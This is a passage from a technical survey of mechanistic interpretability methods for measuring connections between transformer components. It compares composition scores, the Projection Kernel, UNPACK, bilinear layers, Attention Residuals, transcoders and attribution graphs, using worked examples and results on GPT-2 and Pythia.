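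In another experiment, they replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a vector along the direction of its highest-scoring part, so 8.10 could not pass 9.9 any information from the tokens it attended to. Depending on which way they scaled the vector, 9.9 avoided either the first or the second name in the sentence, regardless of which was the right answer. Random heads and other parts did not have this effect. The result fits the earlier finding from patching that S-Inhibition heads mostly send a position.

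The directions also affect the model's answer. Merullo and colleagues patched them between matched IOI prompts, which removed 97.5% of the logit difference and switched the answer to the other name in 35% of cases. A vector that other researchers had optimised for this purpose with gradients removed 111.5% and switched the answer in 45.1% of cases. The directions found from the weights were therefore almost as effective as one fitted to the task.

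Three of these parts also affect how the model performs a task in which it must name the item missing from the second of two lists. The researchers set these parts to values based on the correct item's position, which raised GPT-2 small's accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. This shows that the channel can steer the model's choice, but not that the model could find the answer this way by itself.

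### Comparing subspaces only

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, drop the gains of both heads. Their measure, the Projection Kernel, is the overlap used above to work out the chance level:

PK = Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ · rⱼ)²

The wᵢ are now any orthonormal basis of the 64 dimensions that the sender writes to, and the rⱼ are any orthonormal basis of the 64 dimensions that the receiving branch reads. PK ranges from 0 to 64. If the two subspaces share exactly five dimensions and are otherwise orthogonal, PK is 5. In the example with gains of 10 and 1, PK is 1 in both rows.

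For random subspaces of GPT-2's size, Yamagiwa and colleagues' approximation gives a normal distribution centered around 5.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The spread in the real model did not match this, even for the kind of weight pairing closest to random, and they advise caution with significance tests based on the approximation.

They compared the two measures on all 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers in GPT-2 small. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

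| Branch | All pairs | Pairs in the top 3% of either measure |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.885 | −0.251 |
| Key | 0.844 | −0.110 |
| Value | 0.866 | 0.186 |

Part of the drop in correlation comes from how the pairs were selected. A pair can enter the last column by scoring high on only one of the measures, which lowers the correlation whenever the measures disagree at all. But someone looking for connections reads only the top of the ranking, where the choice of measure largely determines which pairs they find.

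The top 20 query connections by PK include those from S-Inhibition head 8.10 to Name Mover 9.6 and two of its backups, and the top key connections include several from Previous Token heads to Induction heads. The composition score's top 20 include many early heads with no known role and several value connections from layer 1 to layer 11.

Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of the 144 heads as belonging to the IOI circuit or to the same types as heads in it. They then measured how well the top pairs pick out these heads, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score about 0.25.

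| Branch | Projection Kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Key | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Value | 0.289 | 0.215 |

By this test, the composition score does no better than chance for queries and values. PK is only slightly better than chance for values, where two general measures of matrix similarity reached 0.409 and 0.428. The test also gives credit for pairs of labelled heads, whether or not anyone has found a connection between them. Patching had shown that Duplicate Token and Induction heads act on the keys of the S-Inhibition heads, but none of these connections is among the top 30 by PK.

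PK also did better on average in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). Newer architectures cause problems for both measures. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The product Q(r)K(r)ᵀ then contains a rotation that changes with the distance between tokens, and Merullo and colleagues could not compute clean query and key scores for such models. PK avoids this problem because it uses the query or key matrix alone, and a rotation inside the head doesn't change which directions of the stream the head reads. But in Qwen2 and many other recent models, groups of heads share their key and value matrices, so PK cannot distinguish between connections into the same group.

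### Connections with MLP layers

Both measures leave out MLP layers, although the same multiplication works for them. Each column of an MLP's input matrix M is the direction that one neuron reads, and each row of its output matrix N is the direction that one neuron writes. With E for the embedding and U for the unembedding, the products are:

| Connection | Product |
|---|---|
| Token to neuron | E M |
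| Token to neuron, through head s | E V(s) O(s) M |
| Neuron to the query branch of head r | N Q(r) |
| Neuron to a neuron in a later MLP layer | N M(later) |
| Neuron to logits | N U |

Elhage and colleagues point out that in a one-layer model, the first two products show how strongly each token excites or inhibits a neuron, either from the neuron's own position or from a position the head attends to. The last product gives the neuron's direct effect on every logit.

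PK can't distinguish between heads when the receiver is a whole MLP layer. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, which together can read all 768 dimensions of the stream. Every head's 64 dimensions lie inside that space, so PK would be 64 for every head. Analyzing each neuron separately avoids this, but any two MLP layers have about 9.4 million connections between their neurons (3,072 × 3,072).

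The nonlinear function inside the layer also prevents the products from being chained. With attention it is possible to chain them. If the attention weights of two heads are held fixed, the product V(s)O(s)V(r)O(r) describes exactly what the pair copies together, and Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. (In their two-layer model, an ablation of all these pairs at once had little effect on the loss.) No single matrix describes what passes through an MLP layer. For example, suppose a sender adds 1 to the input of a ReLU neuron:

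| Input from all other components | Neuron's output without the sender | With the sender | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The connection from the sender to the neuron has the same strength in all three rows, but the sender's effect on the neuron's output depends on the other inputs. GPT-2's GeLU function is smoother but causes the same difficulty. Elhage and colleagues conclude that researchers need to understand neurons one by one, which is hard because many respond to several unrelated things. Later researchers often replace neurons with learned features and compute virtual weights between the features.

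### When the channel is empty

The weights show what a component could pass on, but whether it does so depends on the prompt. Merullo and colleagues searched for further parts with high scores for the query branch of head 9.9 and found part 0 of head 8.3. Removing it lowered the attention difference on IOI by less than 0.01. On other text, head 8.3 tends to attend to plausible continuations, for instance from "eating" back to "pork", but adding a vector along part 0 did not consistently shift the attention of 9.9 there either. The connection may matter on text that no one has tested, or it may hardly matter at all.

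Yamagiwa and colleagues found a similar puzzle in head 4.7. Measured by PK, it connects strongly to many earlier and later heads. It attends largely to its own position, so it may relay information from earlier layers to later ones. But the residual stream already carries that information forward, and the weights don't show what the head adds.

A head's strongest direction may also be unrelated to the task. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the part with the largest gain in each S-Inhibition head, the attention difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.04. Keeping the part with the highest composition score instead left a difference of about 0.3.

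The composition score has a related weakness even when it covers all directions. The Frobenius norm measures how strongly a matrix responds on average when its inputs are spread equally over all directions. Real activations point in some directions more often than others, so the average includes many inputs that the matrix rarely or never receives.

Normalisation affects the products too. Its learned gain is fixed, so one can multiply it into the input matrix beforehand. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this and similar rewrites change composition scores substantially, even though they leave the model's output unchanged. The divisor differs at every token position. At any one position it scales all the senders to a receiver by the same factor, so their order of strength stays the same. Comparing receivers, positions or prompts requires the divisor's value, which one must run the model to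 get.

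## How strongly do attention and MLP layers drive each other?

Activations show how strongly a model uses a connection on a given prompt, but the meaning of that strength depends on the kinds of components being connected. The sender and the receiver can each be an attention head or an MLP layer, so there are four cases.

### What a sender can change

A sender can change which positions an attention head attends to, through the query and key branches, or what the head copies, through the value branch. An MLP layer has no counterpart to the value branch. Each neuron writes a fixed row of the layer's output matrix, so a sender can only change how strongly the neuron fires.

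| Connection | What the sender changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to attention | Where the later head looks, or what it copies | S-Inhibition heads write into the queries of the Name Movers |
| Attention to MLP | Which neurons fire at the position where the head writes | Heads bring the starting year to MLPs 8 and 9 in the greater-than circuit |
| MLP to attention | Where the later head looks, or what it copies | The first MLP layer writes at a repeated name, and an S-Inhibition head copies from there |
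| MLP to MLP | Which neurons fire in the later layer, at the same position | MLP 10 feeds MLP 11 in the greater-than circuit |

An MLP layer's output can enter a head's query at the same position, and the keys and values that heads at later positions read.

### From one head to one neuron

An early study of the second kind of connection is by Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They chose neurons whose effect on the output is easy to state. For each neuron in the last layers of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, they took the dot product of its output weights with every token's embedding. A neuron with a very high value for one token tends to promote that token when it fires, and they call it a next-token neuron. The strength of the connection from a head to such a neuron is

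score = h · m

where h is the head's output on the prompt and m is the vector of the neuron's input weights.

The experiment used 40 next-token neurons from each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). For each neuron, it used the 20 texts, out of 10,000, that activated the neuron most strongly. A head counted as active on a text if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average head's score.

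One head was active for the "as" neuron after "will be available as early" and "would reach as high", but not after "other kinds of work, such". The neuron fires in all three texts, so other heads must drive it in the last one. Similarly, for a "number" neuron, one head was active in phrases like "debuted at number one" and another in phrases like "passport number".

To check such patterns on a larger scale, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then use the description to predict the head's activity on new texts. The predictions for GPT-2 Large averaged 0.575 on their accuracy measure, on which guessing scores about 0.5. Heads with a clear pattern are therefore probably a minority, although GPT-4 may have missed some patterns. For example, it failed to recognise heads that were active when the text repeated an earlier phrase.

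Setting a head's output to zero lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on texts where the head was active than on texts where it was not. The difference was statistically significant in all three sizes of GPT-2 tested, but the drops were small. Neo and colleagues suggest that this may be because similar heads are active in the same contexts or because backup heads take over. The ablation also removes the head's other effects, so it doesn't isolate the head's connection to the neuron.

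### A common form for both kinds of layer

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, score the connections between all components with a method called UNPACK. It needs one forward pass and uses neither gradients nor a counterfactual prompt. The method starts from the observation that heads and MLP layers both compute a weighted sum:

output = Σₖ φ(S)ₖ · Uₖ

The terms have different meanings in the two kinds of layer:

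| Term | Attention head | MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| k | A source position | A neuron |
| S | The match between the query and each key | The input to each neuron, or pre-activation |
| φ | Softmax | The activation function, such as GeLU |
| U | What the head would copy from each position | What each neuron writes when it fires |

S determines which entries the layer selects, and U holds what the selected entries contribute. Because the residual stream is a sum, UNPACK can split S into one part per sender. For a head with query matrix Q and key matrix K, the match between positions i and j is

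S(i, j) = Σ_c [x(i) Q] · [c(j) K] / √d

Here c(j) is what sender c wrote at position j, and d is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys. For an MLP layer with input matrix M, the pre-activations at position i are

S(i) = Σ_c c(i) M

Both sums are exact if the normalisation's divisor keeps its value from the forward pass. When UNPACK splits the keys, the query x(i)Q must also keep its value. The scores don't include the nonlinear function φ, which comes after the split.

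### Two scores

A head's softmax responds only to differences between positions. If a sender adds 5 to the match at each of three positions, the attention weights stay the same. UNPACK therefore takes the standard deviation of the sender's contributions across source positions. The spread of (5, 5, 5) is 0. The contributions (4, 0, −4) average 0, so their spread is

√[(4² + 0² + (−4)²) / 3] ≈ 3.3

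How far a given spread moves the attention depends on what the other senders contribute:

| Sender's contributions | All other contributions | Attention without the sender | Attention with the sender | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 |
| (4, 0, −4) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 3.3 |
| (4, 0, −4) | (20, 0, 0) | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 3.3 |

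In the last row, the other senders have already fixed the head's attention on one position, so a sender with the same score doesn't visibly change it. The score also covers only the key branch, so a sender with a spread of 0 might still write everything that the head copies.

For an MLP layer, where the size and sign of each pre-activation matter, the score is the length of the sender's vector of contributions. Neo and colleagues' dot product is one entry of that vector, apart from the normalisation. Contributions of 3 and −4 to two neurons have a length of √(9 + 16) = 5. Whether they change anything depends again on the other senders. With ReLU neurons, for example:

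| All other contributions | Outputs without the sender | Total with the sender | Outputs with the sender | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | (1, 6) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | 5 |
| (−5, −1) | (0, 0) | (−2, −5) | (0, 0) | 5 |

In the second row, the +3 raises the first neuron's total from −5 to −2, which is still below zero, and the −4 lowers the total of a neuron that was already inactive.

The two scores also have different units, so a spread of 3.3 in attention scores can't be compared with a length of 5 in pre-activations. We can use the scores to rank the senders to a head or the senders to an MLP layer, but not to tell whether a component drives attention more than it drives MLPs.

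### Dividing credit backwards

To find routes, UNPACK starts at the output and passes credit back through the model:

1. Project each component's output at the last token onto the answer's direction, as in direct logit attribution. The result is the component's starting credit.
2. Divide that credit among the component's source positions or neurons, in proportion to how much each one wrote along a chosen direction. At first this is the answer's direction, and at later steps it is the direction of the component's own output.
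3. Divide each position's or neuron's credit among the senders, in proportion to their parts of S.
4. Treat each sender as a new receiver and repeat until the credit reaches the embeddings.

Heads often attend strongly to the first token of a text while copying almost nothing from it, so using attention weights alone in step 2 can give that token too much credit. On 50 IOI prompts, Chen and colleagues found that dividing credit according to attention weight gave the first token more credit than any other in 32% of cases. Taking into account what the head wrote reduced this to 0%.

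At an attention head, step 3 divides credit separately for the key, query and value branches. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the correct name received the most credit on 97% of prompts with all three branches, compared with 21% with the key branch alone. But UNPACK gives each branch one third of the credit by convention, so it can show which sender is strongest within a branch, but not whether a head depends more on its queries or its values.

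Proportional division becomes unstable when contributions cancel. Suppose a neuron has a credit of 6, and two senders contribute 5 and −3 to its pre-activation. The contributions sum to 2, so the senders' credits would be 6 · 5/2 = 15 and 6 · (−3)/2 = −9. Repeating this over several layers can produce very large credits that have little to do with the logit. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, here 0.8 · 8 = 6.4. The two credits become 4.7 and −2.8, which sum to 1.9 rather than 6.

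This keeps the numbers small, but 4.1 of the original 6 disappears. The limit applies whenever the opposing contributions make up more than a tenth of the absolute total. This probably happens often, given how much cancellation Oskin found between the units of a transformer. Some limit seems necessary, because in a test that removed tokens from 15 short texts in order of their credit, the ranking did no better than chance without it. With the limit, the ranking passed on every text for all factors from 0.2 to 2, so the results of this test don't depend on using 0.8.

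### Do the scores predict damage?

Chen and colleagues tested the scores on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Over 1,000 sentences, they added up each component's scores into all later attention heads and, separately, into all later MLP layers. They then subtracted the component's output from the input of every later attention layer, or of every later MLP layer, and measured the rise in perplexity (how badly the model predicts text) on 200 other sentences.

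The table shows how well the two rankings agreed among components of the same layer. It gives Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over layers.

| Model | Components removed | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These correlations are high, but the researchers used only five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores. Components with well-separated scores are easier to rank than typical ones.

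Chen and colleagues suggest that attention does worse because its scores predict damage less directly, through a changed attention pattern. A mismatch between score and test could also contribute, because subtracting an output from an attention layer's input changes the queries, keys and values together, while the score covers only the keys. They also describe the attention total using absolute mean scores rather than spreads, so the test may provide weaker evidence about the spread than about the length used for MLPs.

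The totals can't show whether the score for each connection is right. Suppose a component has scores of 9 and 1 into two later MLP layers. The total would be 10 even if the two scores were swapped by mistake. The damage would also be the same, because the removal cuts both connections at once. Checking the individual scores would require removing the component's output from one receiving layer at a time, as path patching does.

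The length of a sender's normalised output might predict the damage just as well as UNPACK's score. A long output vector generally produces high scores, and removing it also takes more out of the receivers' inputs. If an MLP layer's input matrix amplified every direction equally, the score would be that length times a constant, and both measures would rank senders in the same order. Real input matrices amplify some directions more than others, so the score could contain more information than length alone. Chen and colleagues did not compare the two measures, so the correlations can't show whether it does.

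The embedding is one of a few components with unusually large effects on the layers that receive their output. At every model size, removing it from the inputs of all MLP layers raised perplexity by more than 1,000. Among the other components, those in early layers had the largest effects through MLPs, while late attention heads had the largest effects through attention.

### Branches of the IOI circuit

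The backward division can start at any component instead of the output. On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues started it at heads in the known circuit and ranked the earlier attention heads by the credit they received through one branch. They excluded heads in layer 0.

| Receiver and branch | Expected senders | Median rank of the highest-placed one | Runs in which one appeared |
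|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers, query | S-Inhibition heads | 1 | 100% |
| S-Inhibition heads, value | Duplicate Token heads | 1 | 95% |
| S-Inhibition heads, value | Induction heads | 2 | 96% |
| Induction heads, key | Previous Token heads | 3 | 98% |

This result agrees well with the connections that Wang and colleagues found by patching, and UNPACK found them without counterfactual prompts. It is also better evidence about single connections than the removal test, because a sender has to rank high for a particular receiver. The ranking used the branch that patching had already identified, but pooling the three branches still gave median ranks between 2 and 4. Excluding layer 0 makes the task easier in one respect, but it also narrows the test by leaving out two of the three Duplicate Token heads, 0.1 and 0.10.

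UNPACK also ranks a Duplicate Token head first among the senders to the Induction heads' queries, and finds one there in every run. Wang and colleagues had patched into those queries and found nothing significant. The results may differ because some sender always ranks first, even when none matters much. A contribution to a query can also have a large score without changing which position gets the most attention. Patching the Duplicate Token heads into these queries with several kinds of counterfactual prompt would help settle the question, but Chen and colleagues leave the connection to future work.

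Credit at the embeddings also shows that being a duplicate removes most of the credit a name would normally get for promoting itself. When the division starts from the repeated name's logit minus the correct name's, the first mention of the repeated name gets 22.2% of the positive credit and the second gets only 7.3%. In prompts without a repetition, the name in the second mention's position gets 23.9% when the division starts from its own logit. In all five Pythia models, the first mention also got more credit than the second, by 25 to 81 percentage points.

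Chen and colleagues used the greater-than task to study connections with MLP layers. They ranked all senders from layer 1 onwards, including MLP layers. Components that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had placed anywhere in their circuit had a median rank of 10, compared with 22 for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than for IOI, and a component can be in the circuit without feeding the particular receiver under study.

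### Components that act like a bias

The rankings exclude layer 0 because Chen and colleagues found that its components keep high credit even when the prompt no longer contains the task. Much of what these components supply therefore can't be specific to the task. They act more like a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its input regardless of the prompt.

Dividing a pre-activation into shares doesn't separate such a constant from a signal. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 4. A layer-0 component contributes 3, as it does on nearly every prompt, and a later head contributes 1 only when a name is repeated. The layer-0 component gets three quarters of the credit, although only the head carries information about the repetition. Path patching between prompts with and without a repetition would give the layer-0 component a score of 0, because its contribution is the same in both.

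The constant part can still be necessary. If the neuron fired only above 3.5, removing either contribution would stop it from firing. UNPACK is not fully consistent about constants, though, because it leaves the model's bias parameters out of the division. A constant therefore gets credit if a layer-0 component supplies it, but not if it is a bias parameter.

Credit is also summed over many routes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MLP layers and early heads can collect large totals simply because so many routes pass through them. In one example, the strongest route into the value branch of S-Inhibition head 8.6 runs from the repeated name's embedding through the first MLP layer and carries 14.5% of the positive credit. That route is a plausible part of the mechanism, because the head needs information about the name. A high total for the first MLP layer would not show that this route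 matters, since the total also includes the layer's routes through many other components. Subtracting each component's credit on control prompts, much as Ferrando and Voita did for generic heads in their information flow routes, might remove some of the credit that comes from the number of routes alone.

### MLP layers that multiply out exactly

UNPACK has to hold parts of the computation fixed because an ordinary MLP layer can't be split by sender. With ReLU neurons, the layer's hidden activations are its pre-activations times a vector of ones and zeros that switches each neuron on or off. This vector depends on the total input, and *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) points out that the only general way to find it is to run the layer, so the vector can't explain why the layer responded as it did.

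A bilinear MLP layer avoids the problem by replacing the activation function with a product. Each neuron reads the stream twice, with two different sets of weights, and multiplies the results:

MLP(x) = [(x M₁) ⊙ (x M₂)] N

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. This function is still nonlinear, but multiplying out the brackets splits it exactly into pairs of senders. Suppose the embedding contributes 2 to a neuron's first reading and 1 to its second, and a head contributes 1 and −3. The neuron's output is (2 + 1) · (1 − 3) = −6, which consists of four products:

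| | Embedding in the second reading (1) | Head in the second reading (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedding in the first reading (2)** | 2 | −6 |
| **Head in the first reading (1)** | 1 | −3 |

The embedding alone accounts for 2 and the head alone for −3. The other two products, −6 and 1, depend on both components, so a single number for the connection from the head to the neuron would have to leave them out or split them between the components by some rule.

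Stream entries j and k jointly drive neuron i with strength M₁(j, i) · M₂(k, i). These strengths form a third-order tensor, a table with three indices, and depend only on the weights, so they are the same on every prompt. Sharkey uses the tensor to extend Elhage and colleagues' expansion into routes to a one-layer transformer with an MLP. Besides the direct route and the routes through heads alone, the output now contains four kinds of term that pass through the MLP. Token embeddings directly supply both readings in one kind, attention heads supply both in another, and in the remaining two a head supplies one reading and an embedding the other.

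The expansion treats the attention weights as fixed and omits normalisation. It also grows quickly. The last MLP layer of a model with GPT-2 small's layout has 156 senders, which would give 156² = 24,336 products per neuron. With fixed attention weights, the first bilinear layer multiplies embeddings in pairs, the second forms products of up to four embeddings, and the twelfth forms products of up to 2¹² = 4,096. Sharkey works out only the one-layer case.

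An eigendecomposition can make each layer's products easier to read. For a chosen output direction, the layer computes a weighted sum of products of stream entries, which equals a sum of squares:

Σₖ λₖ (x · vₖ)²

Each vₖ is a direction in the stream, and λₖ determines how strongly the square of the input's component along vₖ raises or lowers the output. For example, a neuron that computes the product ab can be written as ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) introduced this method for bilinear layers and found that weight decay and noise during training made the directions easier to interpret. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) found that a small number of directions captured much of the structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling.

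In earlier experiments that Sharkey cites, on models of about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers performed at least as well as ReLU and GeLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU layers. But the exact expansion applies only to models built with bilinear layers. SwiGLU layers apply an activation function to one of the two readings, which again prevents the split.

### Learned weights over earlier layers

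Attention Residuals, which the developers of the Kimi models introduced in 2026, change the residual stream instead of the MLP. An ordinary stream adds up all earlier outputs with equal weight. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains, the sum grows with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks. With Attention Residuals, each layer instead reads a weighted average. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer l is

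a(l) = Σᵢ α(l, i) · v(i)

where v(0) is the embedding, every other v(i) is the output of an earlier layer, and the weights α come from a softmax and sum to one. "Layer" here means an attention layer or an MLP layer, counted separately. Each layer has its own learned query vector, which it compares with the normalised earlier outputs, so the weights can differ from token to token.

These weights look like connection strengths that the model itself computes. In the full version, a layer can select any earlier attention or MLP output individually (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). To save resources, the Block version adds up the outputs within each block and gives the sum one weight. In the large language model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), each block covers four attention layers and four MLP-type layers. In the report's experiments on models of 5 to 15 billion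 parameters, the Block version lowered the loss by about 0.017. A weight on such a block doesn't show which of its eight outputs the receiving layer uses. The weights also apply only across layers, so they don't show which token positions a head attends to.

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) compares the weights that a 600-million-parameter model learned during training with the damage caused by removing each source. The model had to look up a value in a short list of key-value pairs and choose it from four candidates. To remove a source, Javadov set its weight to zero and scaled up the others so that they summed to one. The damage is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer, averaged over 200 prompts.

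| Source | Weight in attention layers | Damage | Weight in MLP layers | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Older completed blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Most recent completed block | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Current block so far | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

MLP layers put more than twice as much weight on the current block as on the embedding, but removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current block. The most recent completed block got about a tenth of the weight in both attention and MLP layers, and removing it changed almost nothing.

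Averaging explains part of the difference. Nearly all the damage from removing the embedding came from MLP layers in the first third of the model, while the weights in the table are averages over all depths. The weights also cover only the last token of prompts the model answered correctly, and the ablations had no such restriction. Each weight also multiplies a vector, so a small weight on a long vector may contribute more than a large weight on a short one. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector and comparing the results layer by layer would be a fairer test of what the weights can predict.

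The embedding was important for early MLP layers, which fits the Pythia results, where removing it from MLP inputs also did exceptional damage. Older blocks mattered mainly to attention in the last third of the model, where removing them lowered the log-probability by 1.73.

Javadov also loaded an ordinary model of the same size into the same software. This model had never learned depth weights, so the software filled them in with a fixed rule that favours the current block. With S sources, the current block gets a weight of

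e³ / (S − 1 + e³)

which falls from 0.95 for two sources to 0.74 for eight. The resulting weights were identical in attention and MLP layers and averaged 0.84 on the current block, exactly as the rule predicts. Someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that this model relies on recent layers, when the pattern comes entirely from the software.

The experiment covers one trained model and one artificial task, on which the model chose the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Javadov also notes that a source whose removal has no effect may still carry information that other sources can replace. The most recent completed block could be such a source, and removing it together with each of the others could test this.

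## Can connections be traced between features inside the layers?

An attention head or MLP layer does many unrelated jobs, so a single connection strength between two of them can mix several signals. In the earlier example, component m passed p's signal to u and q's signal to v, but the connection scores couldn't show which chains carried a signal. If m's two signals were separate units in the graph, p would connect only to the first and q only to the second, and the graph would show the two chains that carry a signal, from p to u and from q to v.

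Single neurons are smaller units, but many respond to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train additional networks to find features, units that ideally respond to one recognisable kind of input, such as Polish surnames.

### Replacing an MLP layer with features

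A sparse autoencoder, the standard tool for finding features, rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, but it doesn't explain how the layer computes those activations. To connect a feature before an MLP layer to one after it, a researcher has to trace the connection through thousands of neurons, and the gradient through those neurons changes with the prompt. In an example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), patching on one prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether the Polish feature always has this effect.

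Dunefsky and colleagues use transcoders instead, which imitate the MLP layer. A transcoder receives the layer's input x and tries to produce the layer's output:

z(k) = ReLU(x · r(k) + b(k))

MLP(x) ≈ Σₖ z(k) · w(k) + constant

Feature k reads the direction r(k), has bias b(k) and activation z(k), and writes along the direction w(k). Training minimises the squared error of the output plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any one token. A transcoder usually has far more features than the stream has dimensions.

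In a blind test, the researchers looked at the texts that most strongly activated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from the same layer of Pythia 410M. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. Transcoders trained on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters reproduced the models' predictions at least as well as autoencoders did when few features were active.

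### The connection between two features

Let s be a feature in one layer's transcoder and t a feature in a later one. Normalisation aside, t reads a stream that contains the output of the earlier transcoder as one of its terms:

x = … + Σₖ z(k) · w(k) + …

Taking the dot product with r(t) gives the input to t's ReLU, and the sum splits into one part per earlier feature. The part that comes from s is

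z(s) · [w(s) · r(t)]

The activation z(s) depends on the prompt. The factor in brackets is a virtual weight, like the products of weight matrices between whole components, and stays the same on every prompt. An ordinary MLP layer has no such fixed factor. If the factor is 0.5, s adds 1.5 to the input of t on a prompt where its activation is 3, and nothing on a prompt where it is inactive.

A signal can also travel through an attention head to a later position. With the attention weight A(i, j) held at its value from the ordinary run, the part of t's input at position i that comes from position j through a given head is

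A(i, j) · [x(j) V O · r(t)]

Because x(j) is also a sum, s contributes A(i, j) · z(s) · [w(s) V O · r(t)] to this. The bracketed term is again fixed, but two factors, A(i, j) and z(s), now depend on the prompt. To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start at a feature of interest, keep the largest contributions to it, and then do the same for the features that made those contributions.

The same product works for token embeddings. One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small had its highest scores for "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames. A researcher can therefore guess what the feature detects from the weights, before looking at texts that activate it.

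### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic extended this approach, using a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoders reads the stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, whereas a feature in Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders helps reconstruct the output of only one layer.

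A cross-layer transcoder shortens the routes between features because a single feature can write to many layers. Models often repeat a signal in many layers, and a separate transcoder per layer needs a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1. In a pair of graphs for one such analogy, the average route from a token to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. But if the model does pass the signal from layer to layer, a single feature that writes to all of them misrepresents how the model works. In the same example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph cannot show.

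An attribution graph describes one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each position, the output logits, and error nodes, which stand for the part of each MLP output that the features fail to reconstruct. The edge from feature s to feature t is

edge(s → t) = z(s) · Σₚ w(s) P r(t)

The sum runs over every path p through the residual stream and the attention heads. P is the product of A(i, j)VO for the heads on the path, or the identity matrix if the path stays in the stream. For a cross-layer feature, each layer it writes to adds its own paths. An edge can pass through several attention heads, though not through another MLP feature, so it isn't always a connection in the strict sense. With attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed, a feature's incoming edges and its bias add up to the input of its activation function.

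This linearity limits what a feature can compute in one step. Suppose a feature receives one contribution from each of two addends and should fire whenever their sum is 5. It must then fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The total input for these two problems equals the total for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. If the first two inputs are positive, at least one of the others must be positive, so the feature also fires for a sum of 4 or 6. Consistent with this, Ameisen and colleagues found "lookup" features between the features for the addends and those for the sum when Haiku added 36 and 59. One such feature represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

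Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If G is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on every other, along routes of any length, is

G + G² + G³ + … = (I − G)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500. The influence calculation ignores the signs of the edges, so routes that cancel each other out still count as influential and stay in the graph. As a result, a node's influence can be much larger than its net effect.

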